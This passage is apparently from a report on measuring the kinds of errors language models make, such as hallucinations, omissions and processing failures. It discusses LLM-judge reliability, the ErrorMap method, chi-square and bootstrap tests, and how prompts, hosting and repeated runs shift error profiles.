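Each of the two error rows shows the question type on which GPT-4o mini made that error most often. Its hallucination rate was less than twice that of the other models, but its omission rate was at least 30 times theirs. A hospital that checked only for invented findings would therefore underestimate how much worse GPT-4o mini was.

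However, Gemini's labels overstate how often answers are flawed. Radiologists reviewed 1,200 of the answers, including 121 that Gemini had marked as flawed, and eventually judged 99 of those 121 to be accurate and complete. They also found 12 flawed answers that Gemini had passed. Gemini flagged 10.1% of the sample, while the radiologists found faults in 2.8%. Overall agreement was still 90.5%, because most answers were good. GPT-4o mini may well omit more than the others, but the true gap is probably much smaller than the one in the table, particularly if Gemini's false alarms fell mostly on GPT-4o mini's answers.

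### Describing thousands of failures

Most benchmarks publish only accuracy, so comparing error profiles across many of them requires someone to label the failures afterwards. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, describe a way to do this with language models. Their method, ErrorMap, works without a fixed list of errors:

1. A language model receives a question, a wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and any correct answers that other models gave.
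2. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and writes a short label for the first major error.
3. A language model groups these labels into categories and revises the categories as it reads further batches.
4. It then assigns every error to a category.

The researchers applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, tables and computer code. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. This produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 error categories meant for comparing models over time. "Missing required element", which includes omitted fields, was the second most common category, while "Factual error", which covers inaccurate and fabricated information, ranked eleventh.

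Models differed in the kinds of errors they made. Among several models tested on the same benchmarks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite made the most missing-content errors and the fewest formatting errors, while Claude 3.5 Haiku made more logic errors than the others. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4o made a higher proportion of reasoning errors than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which made significantly more factual errors.

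ErrorMap is good for discovering unanticipated kinds of failure, but it is less suitable for counting hallucinations and omissions in record lookup. It labels only the first major error, so an omission that follows a wrong value is not counted. ErrorAtlas also leaves out many extraction tasks, because a bare answer gives the labelling model little evidence of what went wrong. Its categories do not correspond one-to-one with the ones used here. A date from the wrong row of the medicines register could be an "incorrect identification" or a "factual error", and an unreadable reply could be an "output formatting error".

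The researchers tested the category labels by showing another language model the assigned category and a random one. It picked the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since a random category will often be obviously wrong. Telling "missing required element" from "incomplete reasoning" would be harder.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Two models that fail in the same way will still have slightly different counts on any one test. A *chi-square test* checks whether a difference is larger than expected from chance. The test starts from the assumption that Models A and B have the same error profile. Together they have 36 hallucinations, 28 omissions and 16 processing failures. Each model made 40 of these errors, so if their profiles are the same, each should have about half of every total.

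| | Model A | Model B | Expected for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 28 | 8 | 18 |
| Omission | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Processing failure | 4 | 12 | 8 |

For each of the six counts, the test squares the difference from the expected number, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. Both models differ from the expected numbers by the same amounts, so:

Chi-square = 2 × (10²/18 + 6²/14 + 4²/8) = 20.3

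The result has 2 *degrees of freedom*, because two of Model A's three counts, together with the 40 failures and the combined totals, determine all the others. Chance would then produce a chi-square of 20 or more only about once in 25,000 tests. If the test's assumptions hold, the two models almost certainly fail in different ways.

One of those assumptions is that the failures are independent, which is doubtful in a lookup test. Suppose the 200 questions are about 50 records, with four questions on each, and a model that has trouble with a record makes the same kind of error on all four. Model A's 28 hallucinations would then come from only seven records. Counting each record once gives 7 hallucinations, 2 omissions and 1 processing failure for Model A, and 2, 5 and 3 for Model B. The percentages are the same, but with a quarter as many independent failures, the chi-square falls to about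 5, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 8% of the time.

Both models answer the same questions, so a badly worded question or a very long record can make both fail. A standard chi-square test, however, treats their failures as if they came from two separate sets of questions.

*Resampling by question*, a form of the method known as the bootstrap, deals with this:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
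2. For each question drawn, take the labels of both models.
3. Calculate the difference between the models, for example in their hallucination rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval.

Taking both labels together keeps the link between the models. If the questions come in groups, such as four questions about one record, the evaluator should draw whole records in the first step.

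Pairing the two models' results by question can make the interval narrower. Models A and B have hallucination rates of 14% and 4%, a difference of 10 percentage points. If they never hallucinate on the same question, the 95% interval for the difference is about 4 to 16 points. If Model A also hallucinates on all eight questions where Model B does, the interval is about 6 to 14 points, because the choice of those questions affects both models equally.

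The two medical studies allowed for shared material when they compared accuracy, but not fully when they compared types of error. Sulaimanov and colleagues used Cochran's Q, a test for several models that answer the same items, and checked the results with a statistical model that allowed for differences between articles and fields. Accuracy varied much more by field than by article. They published no equivalent test for omissions. A simple chi-square test on the omissions and wrong values of Claude and Sonar Pro gives about 30 with 1 degree of freedom, which would normally be strong evidence of a difference, but the difference might not appear on a form with other fields if most of Sonar Pro's extra omissions came from one or two fields. Resampling the 91 articles would not reveal this, because every sample would contain the same 22 fields.

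Shin and colleagues grouped answers by report when comparing overall failure rates, but compared the types of error with ordinary chi-square tests, which assume that answers are independent. The answers were far from independent, because each of the 200 reports supplied 10 questions and each model answered every question twice. The test for hallucinations gave a 2.9% probability that chance alone would produce such a difference, and a test that grouped answers by report might not have found the difference significant.

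### When errors are few

An error profile becomes harder to measure as models improve, because there are fewer errors to classify. Hallucinations make up 70% of Model A's 40 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Suppose a better model fails on only five of the 200 questions, and three of those failures are hallucinations. Its hallucination share is 60%, but the interval is 23% to 88%, so hallucinations could be most of the model's failures or only about a quarter of them. If a second rater relabeled one hallucination as an omission, the share would fall by 20 points.

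The same three hallucinations give a rate of 1.5% across all 200 questions, with an interval of 0.5% to 4.3%. So the model rarely hallucinates, although its most common kind of error is not yet known.

A common rule for the chi-square test is that every expected count should be at least five. If the rarest type makes up 20% of a model's errors, the test needs about 25 errors from each model. A model with 80% accuracy makes that many in 125 questions, but a model with 98% accuracy needs 1,250. Evaluators who can't write that many questions could combine the two rarest types, if they decide to before seeing the results.

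ErrorAtlas has the same problem. Its 7,000 failures average about 85 per model, or five per model in each of the 17 categories. That is enough to identify common errors across all the models, but not to compare two models on a rare error.

### Does the profile belong to the model?

A model that is cautious on one task can be prone to guessing on another. The table uses Cheng and colleagues' results from two tests, one of unaided recall and one with web search. The shares of wrong answers are calculated as before.

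| Model | Recall: not attempted | Recall: wrong | Search: not attempted | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 31% | 9.1% | 13% |
| o3 | 1.9% | 41% | 7.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.6% | 16% | 22.5% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 10.5% | 69% | 7.2% | 27% |

On recall questions, GPT-5 declined seven times as often as o3, but on the test with search the two declined at almost the same rate. GPT-5 mini declined far more often than o4-mini on both tests. So some of the difference between GPT-5 mini and o4-mini probably comes from the models themselves, while the difference between GPT-5 and o3 depends heavily on the task. The two tests have different questions, so search may not be the only reason the gap between GPT-5 and o3 changed.

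The prompt can also change which questions a model gets wrong without changing its accuracy. When Shin and colleagues added the patient's personal details to the prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy went from 84.0% to 83.9%. Yet 131 of its 2,000 answers went from accurate to flawed, so almost as many must have improved. The researchers ran each version of the prompt only once, so some of these changes may be unrelated to the added details.

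In one case the details clearly affected the answer. A question assumed that the patient had a broken fourth rib, which the report didn't confirm. Given only the report, Grok replied that the report didn't mention such a fracture. Given the patient's age and insurance as well, Grok described how a rib fracture heals, "especially at age 87", and added that Medicare should cover the follow-up visits. Across the three models, 317 accurate answers became flawed when the researchers added personal details, and 94 of those contained a hallucination linked to the details.

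The company that hosts a model can also affect its results. Several companies may host the same open model, and some reduce the precision of its numbers or limit the length of its replies to save money. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 such services with copies of the same models that Artificial Analysis ran itself, and 24 scored significantly lower. The index measures accuracy rather than types of error, but a limit on reply length would probably add omissions and processing failures in particular. An evaluator could easily blame the model for these errors, as they could with the token limit that lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on mathematical problems by more than 45 points.

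Results also vary between runs with identical settings. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered 161 questions about scientific images three times each. Models that solved similar numbers of questions at least once differed greatly in how many they solved every time. Two models could have the same omission rate on a single run even if one omits a different medicine each time and the other always omits the same one. Asking again may recover the missing medicine only from the first model.

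An evaluator can test whether a difference comes from the models or the prompt by giving both models the same questions under several reasonable prompts, with several runs of each. If Model A hallucinates more than Model B under every prompt, that would be good evidence that the models differ, at least for that register. If the gap disappears when the prompt includes "Write 'not recorded' if the field is blank", changing the prompt is the easier remedy. The evaluator would then have to check that Model A hadn't started to write "not recorded" for fields that have a value.
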